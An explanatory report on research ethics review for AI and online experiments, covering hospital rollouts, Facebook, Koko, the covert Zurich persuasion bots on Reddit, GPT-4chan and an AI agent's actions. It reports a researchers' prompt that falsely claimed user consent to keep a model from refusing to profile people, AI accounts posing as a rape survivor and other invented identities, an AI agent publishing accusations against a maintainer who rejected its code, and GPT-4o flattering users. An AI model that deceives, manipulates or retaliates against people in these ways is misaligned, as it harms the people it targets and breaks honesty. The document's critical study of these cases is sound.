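WHO doesn't say how many patients were harmed or how the hospitals classified their rollouts. But a hospital could easily have called this quality improvement, because it was buying a product from its existing supplier, for its own patients, with no research question in mind. Even an ethics committee might have asked mostly about privacy and consent. The hospitals needed a trial period in which the model ran silently and staff compared its alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis.

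Accuracy alone would not have been enough either. WHO cites a randomised trial in which a model predicted sepsis three hours earlier than in the comparison group, but deaths and length of stay did not change. Makridis and colleagues cite work suggesting that early detection by AI could cut deaths by 20%. A hospital can't tell from a sales brochure which result it will get.

### Questions for classifying a rollout

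A hospital can sort most AI projects with six questions:

1. Would it introduce the tool in the same way if nobody were studying the results? If not, the rollout itself is probably part of the research.
2. Does the team want an answer that holds for other hospitals? If so, at least the analysis is research.
3. Has anyone independent shown that the tool works on similar patients? If not, the hospital should treat it as untested, however many customers it has.
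4. Does the research part involve contact with patients or staff, or information that identifies them? If not, it has no human subjects in the legal sense.
5. Does federal funding or the hospital's own policy require review, and does any exemption apply?
6. Who will notice if the tool fails, and who can switch it off? This needs an answer whatever the project is called.

Suppose a hospital buys a tool to rank emergency patients by urgency. In an initial pilot, the tool scores every arrival, but the nurses can't see the scores. Staff compare the scores with patients' outcomes so that managers can decide whether to use the tool. This is quality improvement. If the nurses then started using the scores, it would probably still be quality improvement, provided there was good evidence from similar hospitals. Without that evidence, the hospital would be trying an untested tool on patients, and a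 committee should see the plan first.

Next, the hospital shows nurses the scores only on randomly chosen days, to find out whether the sickest patients get treatment sooner. The study design now determines when nurses can use the tool, so the rollout is research by NIH's guidance and by OHRP's question. A manager who wanted the answer only for this hospital could argue that the knowledge isn't generalizable, but relying on that argument would be unwise. The team should apply for review before the first random day. It can request expedited review and a waiver of consent, but a bad ranking could delay care for a critically ill patient, so the committee may well find more than minimal risk and require full review.

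Finally, the team writes a paper. Publishing the pilot doesn't turn it into research, though NIH wants the paper to say clearly that it reports quality improvement. The randomised phase was research whether or not anyone published it. If the team goes back to the pilot data to answer a new question that interests other hospitals, that analysis is also research, but it may have no human subjects if the researchers can't identify the patients. A journal may ask for the committee's decision on any of this work, so the team should get a written ruling before the pilot starts.

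## Reviewing companies' experiments on users

Technology companies experiment on people far more often than hospitals do. Their usual method is the A/B test, in which a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. *Power Analysis Is Essential* (Kohavi et al., 2026) reports that Microsoft alone runs 100,000 of these a year. Many test details such as the colour of a button and don't need ethics review. But a company can use the same method to test whether gloomy posts make people gloomy, or whether a machine can comfort someone in distress, and it usually doesn't need anyone's permission for that either.

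### Facebook's emotion experiment

In January 2012 Facebook altered the News Feed, its main page of friends' posts, for 689,003 people, to test whether emotions spread through a social network. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University when the experiment ran.

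The feed already left out many posts, because people's friends write more than anyone can read. For some users, the experiment gave each post containing a positive word a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the feed loaded. Other users lost posts with negative words in the same way. Each of these groups had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. The experiment lasted a week, and about 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted during it. Software counted the words, so the researchers read no posts.

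The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words per 10,000 in their own updates, and four more negative ones. Hiding negative posts led to seven fewer negative words and six more positive ones. The largest of these differences was 0.02 standard deviations, which only a huge sample could have detected. People also wrote about 3% less when they saw fewer positive posts.

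These numbers give little evidence that the typical user was harmed much, though counting emotional words is a crude measure of mood. But an average over 155,000 people could hide a serious effect on a few who were already depressed, and the paper reports no attempt to find them. An ethics committee would probably have asked about these users.

Cornell's committee never reviewed the experiment. In a statement reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, the university said that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, not the data, so the committee concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on humans. But the paper reporting the experiment credits all three authors with designing the research, which is more than the "initial discussions" in Cornell's account.

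Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, had heard a slightly different version. Retraction Watch quotes her as saying that the authors reported Cornell's approval to use a "pre-existing dataset". Regulators had rejected a similar argument about the Michigan checklist because the data did not exist yet, but Fiske presumed that Facebook's data already existed when the authors applied to Cornell's committee. If so, the argument is sounder, but it leaves a large gap in ethics review, because academics can help plan an experiment, let a company run it, and then ask their university only about the finished data.

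After the public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). The journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to do so when it collected the data, so the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the study. Verma was still concerned that Facebook might not have respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

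According to the paper, users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy. That was hardly informed consent, since nobody learns a study's purpose, length or risks by opening an account. The stronger defence would have been that the study didn't need consent. A committee could plausibly have found the risk minimal and waived the requirement, perhaps on condition that Facebook told people afterwards.

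### Koko's test of GPT-3

Koko is a nonprofit whose users ask each other for emotional support online. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced in the Twitter thread *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people* that the service had tried out GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. People replying to a request for help could have the model draft a message, which they then edited, sent or rejected. The test covered about 30,000 messages, and he reported that recipients rated the machine-drafted ones significantly higher than messages people wrote alone and that response times halved. Morris added that the high ratings stopped once people learned that a machine had helped.

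Accounts differ on what Koko's users knew. Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko had not informed people first. Morris told Gizmodo that this was a misunderstanding, that Koko had explained the bot when people joined, and that each message the bot helped to write carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Morris's account is difficult to reconcile with the claim that ratings fell when people found out about the bot. Even if every message had the label, a person in distress might not have realised what Koko Bot was, or that they were part of a test.

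According to Canadian Healthcare Technology, Morris also said that the study was "exempt" from informed consent law and pointed out that everyone has to consent to use the service. But exemption is a category within the Common Rule, so Koko needed one only if the rule applied to it. In that case, the study would have had to fit one of the listed exemptions. The one for brief, harmless experiments covers only adults who have agreed in advance to take part in the research, which is different from accepting the terms of a support service.

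Some of the criticism also went too far. Gizmodo wrote that experimenting on people without informed consent is illegal in academic and medical settings, but ethics committees can and do waive consent. A waiver would have been hard to justify for Koko's test, because the recipients were seeking help with their mental health and Koko could easily have asked for their consent. A committee might well have approved the test if it had included a clear notice, the option of a reply written only by a person, and a plan for anyone in crisis.

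Koko withdrew the feature because, in Morris's words, it "felt like an inauthentic experience", although the ratings and response times alone would have been a reason to keep it. User ratings can also mislead a company with a much larger product. In 2025, OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o that had done well in A/B tests flattered people excessively.

### Review boards inside companies

The year before the Facebook paper came out, the law professor Ryan Calo suggested a remedy in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (Calo, 2013). He began by observing that an academic who studies people to help them must justify the study in advance, while a company can use the same techniques to profit at its customers' expense. One of his examples is banks using software to process transactions in whatever order produces the most overdraft fees.

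Calo thought that ordinary ethics committees would suit companies badly, since companies have to move fast, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. Calo proposed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, or another body should commission a report on the ethics of consumer research, modelled on the Belmont Report. Every company that studies consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees trained in fields such as law and engineering.

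The committee would take its questions from the report. It could quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers and look harder at others, such as a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through adverts before they demand a refund. Calo doesn't say whether the committee could stop that study. Companies might join because a good enough committee could protect them from FTC action, though Calo expected some to game the system.

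Facebook set up an internal review system after the scandal. In October 2014 it conceded that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the emotion study. It introduced closer review for research on particular groups, on deeply personal matters such as emotions, or with academics. The emotion study would have met at least two of these conditions.

*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016), written by a Facebook employee, describes the two-stage system the company had settled on by 2016. Employees first propose a project to a research lead, an expert in the field with some training in ethics. The lead can quickly approve routine product tests, but sensitive proposals go to a group of five. The group weighs the benefits to users and to general knowledge against risks such as loss of privacy or harm to vulnerable people, and can consult outside experts. Research starts only when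 the full group agrees that the benefits are clear and that the researchers have dealt with the possible downsides, so in principle any one member can block a project.

That is a stronger veto than a university committee has, because university committees decide by majority. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*, a paper by Jackman and a colleague, Lauri Kanerva, describes a standing committee of five employees with expertise in law, ethics, communications and policy. The Benton Institute adds that Facebook declined to name them. The group's membership is weaker than an American ethics committee's because it has no outside member, and all five are paid by the company whose products they review. Jackman doesn't say how many proposals the group rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used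 the veto.

The research lead's discretion is another weak point, but some filter is unavoidable. If five people each spent an hour on every one of Microsoft's 100,000 annual tests, the reviews would take about 500,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 280 people. To rely less on one manager's judgment, a company could have an outsider check a random sample of the tests that leads approve alone.

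Others developed Calo's idea after the Facebook affair. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule* describes a paper by Jules Polonetsky, Omer Tene and Joseph Jerome on ethical structures for data research outside universities. A board reviewing chatbot experiments could follow the same pattern, but it would also need to ask questions specific to chatbots. Users may confide in a chatbot, so a change in its tone can matter more than a change in a page's layout. If a company measures success by ratings or return visits, the board should ask whether flattering users or making them dependent would also raise those figures. It should also ask how many of the users are likely to be children or in distress, and what result would end the test early. For experiments like Koko's, the board would need at least one clinician, preferably one who doesn't work for the company.

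### Would review protect the wrong thing?

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer objects to treating experiments as especially dangerous. If a company may give everyone version A, or everyone version B, without asking them, then giving each version to half of them wrongs nobody. Yet people often object to the comparison but accept either version untested. Meyer told Nautilus that becoming a chief executive doesn't give anyone magical knowledge of what works. A review that applies only to experiments can therefore protect a company's existing practices, even bad ones, and reward managers who act on a hunch.

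Meyer gives the example of Pearson, an education company that randomly assigned schools to one of three versions of its teaching software, two of which showed students encouraging messages. Critics attacked Pearson for experimenting on students, though apparently nobody had complained about the old software, which had no messages. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts and shown messages to everyone, it might have made the software worse without finding out.

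*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) looked for this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In one study, similar to the Michigan checklist, some participants read that a hospital director had printed safety steps on doctors' badges, and others read that the director had put them on posters. A third group read that the director had randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. The badges averaged 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment averaged 2.74.

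Meyer and colleagues found a similar gap in eight of the nine topics they tested, all except basic income, and healthcare workers showed it as strongly as the public. In the four studies where the team analysed people's reasons, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that the patients had not consented or had not been told, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy. Neither description mentioned consent.

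*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) explains much of the gap without assuming that people dislike experiments. Suppose a restaurant tests a dairy dessert against one with peanuts. If 30% of customers can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is a problem for 30% of people, but the experiment is a problem for 60%. The experiment should therefore be compared with each person's least favourite option. Meyer's participants had rated only one option each, so Dietvorst and colleagues used new data from 99 people to help estimate the missing ratings. Across the seven scenarios they re-analysed, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the worse option 3.44, so the ratings showed no aversion to experiments.

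They thought the hospital scenario had a different fault. Only the people who read about the experiment learned that the director had two ways to prevent deadly infections and was withholding one from each patient for no stated reason.

Meyer's team replied with new data in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020). They had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment comparing them, so that everyone knew about all the options. In four of five scenarios, people still rated the experiment below their own least favourite policy. Across the five, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. Opinion was divided, though, with 44% ranking the experiment last and 37% ranking it first. In a scenario about blood pressure drugs at a walk-in clinic, 59% ranked it first.

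Another team, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, reproduced the effect in 2023 when they copied one of the original studies exactly, but did not find it generally in six studies with altered wording and questions. In Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Elbæk says the earlier studies were too narrow to support a general claim. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the team had changed too many things at once to tell which mattered, and that some of its measures did show the effect.

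Some people clearly object to experiments comparing two policies they accept, but how many seems to depend heavily on the wording. Meyer's ethical argument doesn't depend on their being a majority, only on the premise that both versions would be acceptable for everyone. The notorious cases are weakest on this premise, because few people would want Facebook to permanently hide up to 90% of their friends' cheerful posts, or Koko to pass off machine-written sympathy as a person's own. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise argue that people disliked Facebook's treatment itself and would have disliked it even without a control group.

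If a company would be happy to give either version of a feature to all its users, and to tell them so, comparing the two needs little review. If not, somebody should review the change whether or not the company plans an experiment. Facebook's process, as Jackman describes it, begins when an employee proposes research, so a manager who launched the same feature for everyone might never have to consult the group of five.

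### What the law requires

In the US, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which might include misleading users about an experiment. But this power doesn't require companies to get approval before running experiments. The agency can also demand documents from a company it is investigating.

The EU comes closer to requiring review before an experiment begins. Article 2 of its AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. But the second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which *Article 60* regulates for high-risk systems.

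The company must write a plan that sets out the test's aims, methods, participants, duration and monitoring, and send it to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. The authority can refuse the plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow approval by silence. A test may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority. These rules don't replace any ethics review that other laws require.

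Article 61, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires participants to give free and informed consent beforehand. The company must explain the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. People can leave at any time without giving a reason, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. Police can run tests without consent if asking for it would defeat the test's purpose, provided the test doesn't harm the people involved.

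These terms are stricter than the Common Rule's in one respect, because they include no general waiver for low-risk studies. But they apply to few of companies' experiments. High-risk systems are mainly those used in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, which leaves out news feeds and general-purpose chatbots. Article 60 is also limited to tests done before a product goes on sale, while most A/B tests are run on products people already use. Both limits would have excluded Facebook's study, and probably Koko's too.

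The EU changed the dates when it amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended EU AI Act's *Article 113*, the research exemptions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules on real-world testing since 2 August 2026. The amendment extended Article 60 to AI in some products that have their own EU safety rules, and added *Article 60a*, which lets member states allow tests of AI in certain other such products. The National Law Review reports that the amendment also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems in the listed areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

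On a plain reading, a company that wants to try a hiring tool on real applicants before launch now needs a regulator's approval and the applicants' consent. Because of the delay, a competitor can launch a similar tool for every applicant until December 2027 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though data protection and discrimination law still apply. For sixteen months, the Act therefore regulates testing more strictly than launching, which is the imbalance Meyer complains of.

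## Covert AI experiments in online communities

Academics are more likely than companies to face an ethics committee, but the committee may have no power over them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with people on Reddit. A Zurich ethics committee had read the plan seven months before the experiment began and objected to parts of it.

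### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third condition used a model the researchers had trained on replies that had earned deltas, so that it would match the forum's style. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, a model chose the best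 in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the prompt for guessing users' personal details stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. Nobody had consented, and the researchers probably included the claim to keep the model from refusing the task. An ethics committee would have objected to the claim if it had seen the prompts.

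The team used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, and posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* gives examples of accounts with invented life stories. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another wrote "as a Black man" to criticise Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers had approved all of these comments, so human review of each message is a weak safeguard if the reviewer is looking for the wrong things.

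### How good was the evidence?

The personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time (95% confidence interval 13% to 25%), the generic ones 17% (12% to 23%) and the ones in the forum's style 9% (5% to 14%). Human replies earned them 3% of the time. The researchers concluded that AI could be three to six times as persuasive as the forum's human members.

The team replied to 1,061 posts but analyzed only the 478 that weren't later deleted. People who delete a post may be less likely to have awarded a delta, so excluding their posts could inflate the rates. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the AI and human rates, though. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 478 posts produced roughly 70 deltas. Even if the deleted posts had produced none, that would be about 7% of all 1,061, still more than double the human rate.

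The invented identities are a more serious problem. A reader may give way to someone who claims to be a rape survivor out of respect for that experience, whatever the quality of the argument. The experiment didn't test the AI without an invented past, or people who were free to lie, so it can't separate skill at arguing from willingness to deceive. A delta also only shows that a poster publicly acknowledged a change of view, and nobody checked whether posters still held the new view a week later.

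Profiling the users achieved very little, as the personalised replies beat the generic ones by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. If a committee had asked the team to try the generic version first, the team would have avoided secretly guessing the ethnicity and politics of hundreds of people, with almost no loss to the findings.

### How the study got past the committee

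A researcher then employed at the University of Zurich submitted the plan to the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. A university spokeswoman told the Washington Post (Ho, 2025) that the study was part of a project on using AI to reduce polarisation in political discussion. The project had four studies, and only this one used bots.

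The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules, the university told Retraction Watch (*AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review*, 2025). The last recommendation was incompatible with the study, because r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI comments. To follow it, the researchers would have had to redesign the experiment or get the moderators to make an exception.

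The advice didn't bind the researchers. Swiss law requires ethics approval for research on disease and on the human body, but not for most social science. According to the University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018), that holds even when researchers deceive people or study them without their knowledge. Researchers who don't need approval typically apply because a funder or publisher wants to see one. Under its rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), the committee can give a positive, conditionally positive or negative opinion. But the university says that all of these are recommendations and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The team nonetheless wrote in its abstract that the committee had approved the study.

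The university later added that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students worked on it while it ran. This is hard to reconcile with the university's earlier actions. It had given the principal investigator a formal warning and, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, had told the forum's moderators that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. If the principal investigator was the person who had left, a warning could have had little effect.

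### What happened afterwards

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after they had finished collecting data. An article archived by the AI Incident Database describes more than a month of exchanges before the moderators informed the forum on 26 April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team without specifying them. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the profiling might have broken the law, but that her office first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals.

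The university promised to investigate and said that the committee would adopt a stricter process, including contacting online communities before experiments. As of late 2026 there is no known public report from the investigation, but the faculty's forms give some idea of what changed.

Researchers use the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) to decide whether to apply for ethics review. The form asks whether a project might conflict with the norms of a platform or community. Its notes explain that researchers will often need to work with the community's representatives, and that researchers may depart from local rules but must weigh and justify doing so. The question is missing from the Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022),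 which appears to be an earlier version. The new form doesn't mention Reddit, though the Reddit case is the obvious reason for the addition.

In 2022, researchers who answered yes to any of the main questions had to apply for the committee's approval. The 2026 form is weaker because it only recommends applying. A team planning the Reddit experiment today would answer yes to at least three questions, about unaware participants, deception and community norms, but could still decide not to apply.

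The committee's guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), has stricter rules for what follows a deception. Researchers must explain the deception to participants as soon as data collection ends, and if they collected data covertly, they need each person's written consent to use it. On Reddit, that would have meant writing to hundreds of users and discarding the data of everyone who refused or didn't answer.

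The guide allows some changes midway through a project without a new application. The moderators complained that the team had switched from arguments based on people's values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. Under the guide, a group of related studies needs a new application only if a change turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes". A team that has already answered "yes" to deceiving people could add profiling without changing any answer. It would be safer to require a new application for any change in what researchers do to participants or learn about them.

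### The arguments for and against the experiment

The researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They had a point that most studies of AI persuasion use paid volunteers, who know they are being watched and may not react as they would in a real argument. The researchers also chose a forum where people ask others to challenge their views. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* quotes them calling the volume of their comments "negligible". Propagandists can run the same kind of campaign without telling anyone, so society does need to know how well it works.

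Critics disputed both the ethics and the value of the work. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, and rejected the idea that deceiving people without consent was low risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried more about the forum itself, because people who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the science was dubious and that bad science is unethical.

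The critics have the better case, mainly because the most objectionable parts of the study were unnecessary. Hiding the AI was arguably essential to the research question, but having it pose as a rape survivor was not, and it made the results harder to interpret. The researchers also had no good reason not to ask the moderators for permission, except that the moderators would probably have refused.

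### Would a binding committee have stopped it?

If the same plan had gone to an American university with federal funding, the people whose posts the AI answered would clearly have been human subjects under the Common Rule. As in Koko's case, the exemption for brief, harmless experiments would not have applied because nobody had agreed to take part, so the study would have needed a waiver of consent.

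Some of the requirements for a consent waiver would be easy to meet. The team planned to disclose the experiment afterwards and could have messaged each poster. It could also argue that getting ordinary consent was impracticable because it would spoil the result. A sceptical committee would reply that people can agree in advance to an experiment whose details they learn later. The personalised condition would be harder to justify, since the team would have to show that it needed each person's history when the generic condition did not need it.

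The decision would probably depend on whether the study posed no more than minimal risk. Arguing with strangers who may be lying is part of daily life on Reddit, and the University of Zurich called the risks minimal. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, thinks the study probably stopped being low-risk when the AI posed as a trauma therapist, but she admits that a committee might not have foreseen this. The Zurich committee already requires applicants to attach every questionnaire. It could also ask for prompts and a sample of the AI's output, since fifty trial replies would probably have revealed the invented identities.

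An American committee could have refused the plan, but it might well have approved a version with a debriefing and no personal stories. The Common Rule doesn't require researchers to obey a website's rules. Zurich's third recommendation was stricter on this point and would have stopped the experiment as designed if it had been binding.

Even a binding decision might have stopped applying once the lead researcher left. An American committee has authority over its own institution's research, and that authority may not cover someone who leaves and continues without federal money. A university could reduce this problem by stating in each approval that the approval lapses when the lead researcher leaves, and by telling the platform. The researcher could still continue the study but could no longer cite the approval.

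### Who can consent for a community?

Hurst argues that researchers working in a community need permission from whoever is responsible for it, as well as from the participants. The rule began with studies of rural communities and also applies to schools, where researchers ask the administration before approaching pupils. On this view, Reddit's moderators have a similar role because they have taken on the job of protecting the forum.

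The comparison is imperfect, since moderators are volunteers whom members usually don't elect, and most members of a large forum have never dealt with them. Moderators can't consent to deception on behalf of four million people, but they can point out risks that outsiders would miss and refuse access to a space they maintain. Their permission should be required in addition to individual consent.

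A veto for moderators could also block legitimate research. Someone studying whether moderators delete posts unfairly, or whether a platform promotes extremist material, can't let the people under study decide whether the research goes ahead. Zurich's checklist sensibly allows researchers to break local rules if they can justify it. That should be easier to justify for a study that only observes public behaviour than for one that tries to change people's minds. The r/ChangeMyView moderators make a similar distinction. They told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first, and pointed to a list of earlier studies.

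Communities often have to protect themselves because much of the research on them never reaches an ethics committee. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned ethics review or a related term. University of Melbourne researchers ask in Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* whether anyone would have acted against the Zurich accounts if the moderators had not investigated. Reddit has since improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

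### Linux, 4chan and autonomous agents

The University of Minnesota's ethics committee had the authority that Zurich's lacked, but decided it had nothing to review. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether an attacker could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Using false names, they emailed the kernel's maintainers small fixes that would have introduced bugs, and planned to warn them before anyone adopted the code. They consulted the committee only after complaints, and it ruled that the work was not research on humans.

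The ruling relied on the same distinction that makes crowdworkers hard to classify. Wu and Lu said they were studying the process for reviewing code, not the reviewers. But the process consisted of reviewers reading emails, and the experiment worked only if it fooled them. In April 2021, after another member of the group sent more patches that the maintainers distrusted, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the whole university. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. The ban was more effective than the ethics review, but it punished colleagues who weren't involved. Volunteers also had to recheck hundreds of the university's old patches.

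No ethics committee reviewed GPT-4chan. In 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher trained this language model on years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He used it to run bots that posted there more than 30,000 times over a few days, and he released the model for download. Kilcher called it a prank. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, blocked further downloads, but people already had copies. A university might have refused the experiment, but Kilcher was acting independently and didn't need anyone's permission. In cases like this, only the model's host and the forum can intervene.

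With AI agents, even the person running the experiment may not know whom it will affect. In December 2025, the AI Village's agents emailed strangers they had chosen themselves. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice against AI. Its anonymous operator later described the project as a social experiment. A protocol for such a project can't list the participants in advance, so a reviewer would have to limit what the agent may do, such as whom it may contact and what it may publish without a person's approval. Someone also has to watch the agent and be able to switch it off.

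### Getting the answer with consent

Researchers have learned a good deal about AI persuasion without covert experiments. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues recruited people to debate online against either a person or GPT-4. Participants supplied personal details, which were given to some opponents. When GPT-4 had those details, its odds of moving people towards its side were roughly 80% higher than a human opponent's. This tests personalisation more directly than the Reddit study did, because the model used facts that people had volunteered rather than another model's guesses.

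In another experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an AI. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The journal Science has since attached a notice about discrepancies in how the paper reported its analysis, but the authors' reanalysis gave results of the same direction and size, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The Reddit experiment could not have measured a lasting change, because the researchers could not follow up with people without revealing themselves.

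Neither study shows how people behave in an ordinary online argument, which is what the Zurich team wanted to know. A version of the experiment on r/ChangeMyView with participants' consent could come close to showing this. With the moderators' agreement, researchers would invite members to join a study in which AI might write some of the replies to their posts over the next three months. At the end, volunteers would learn which replies AI had written and could withdraw their data. The AI would not be allowed to invent personal experiences. If the true rates were 17% for AI and 3% for people, about 75 posts in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference.

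Volunteers might be unusually interested in AI and more suspicious of every reply. The researchers could check for suspicion by comparing how often volunteers gave deltas to human replies before and after they signed up. If that rate fell sharply, the results would underestimate how persuasive AI is when nobody expects it.

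## Review by research funders

The Reddit researchers could proceed without following the Zurich committee's advice. A funder's advice is harder to ignore because the funder can withhold money until the researchers respond. Funders also see projects early, often before a team has settled on its data and methods.

Governments have long used funding to enforce ethics review of research on people. More recently, funders have begun to ask about harm to people outside the study, which the Common Rule excludes from committee review.

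### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Most AI research at Stanford University goes ahead without review by an ethics committee. Around 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which gives grants to the university's researchers, agreed to withhold funding until applicants completed a separate Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who designed the review, describe it and its first year in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021).

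Applicants attach a statement of at least one page to their grant proposal. They first describe the project's risks to the society it is aimed at, to groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

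The institute judges scientific merit first and sends the panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one from a different field. The panel has included anthropologists, computer scientists, historians and philosophers. Each reader writes comments and gives a score for concern from 1 to 5, which the applicants never see. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must reply.

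The panel's chairs handle the replies, so readers can stay anonymous to colleagues they criticised. The exchange continues by email or in a meeting until the panel is satisfied. As a last resort, the panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

One team of six academics wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel feared that a tutor trained to keep students engaged would focus on those most likely to stay and neglect those likely to drop out, who are often poor. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the system with diverse groups, and work with experts on educational equity. An ethics committee would have reviewed the tests on students but probably not the threat to teachers' jobs.

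The panel got a weaker commitment from a team developing a sensor to detect stress at work. It asked how the design would guard against oppressive employers, and the researchers mostly described how they would protect their own data. They eventually promised to explain the sensor's privacy features in all their papers, and the panel accepted this. Such a promise may influence other researchers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from buying a version without those features.

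### What the review changed

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. All six large projects and ten of the small ones had to reply to the panel, and three of the small ones went through several rounds. The panel eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues in the 35 small proposals. The panel's column includes only issues that the applicants had not already raised.

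| Issue | Proposals where applicants raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is represented in the data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an ordinary ethics committee | 14 | 6 |
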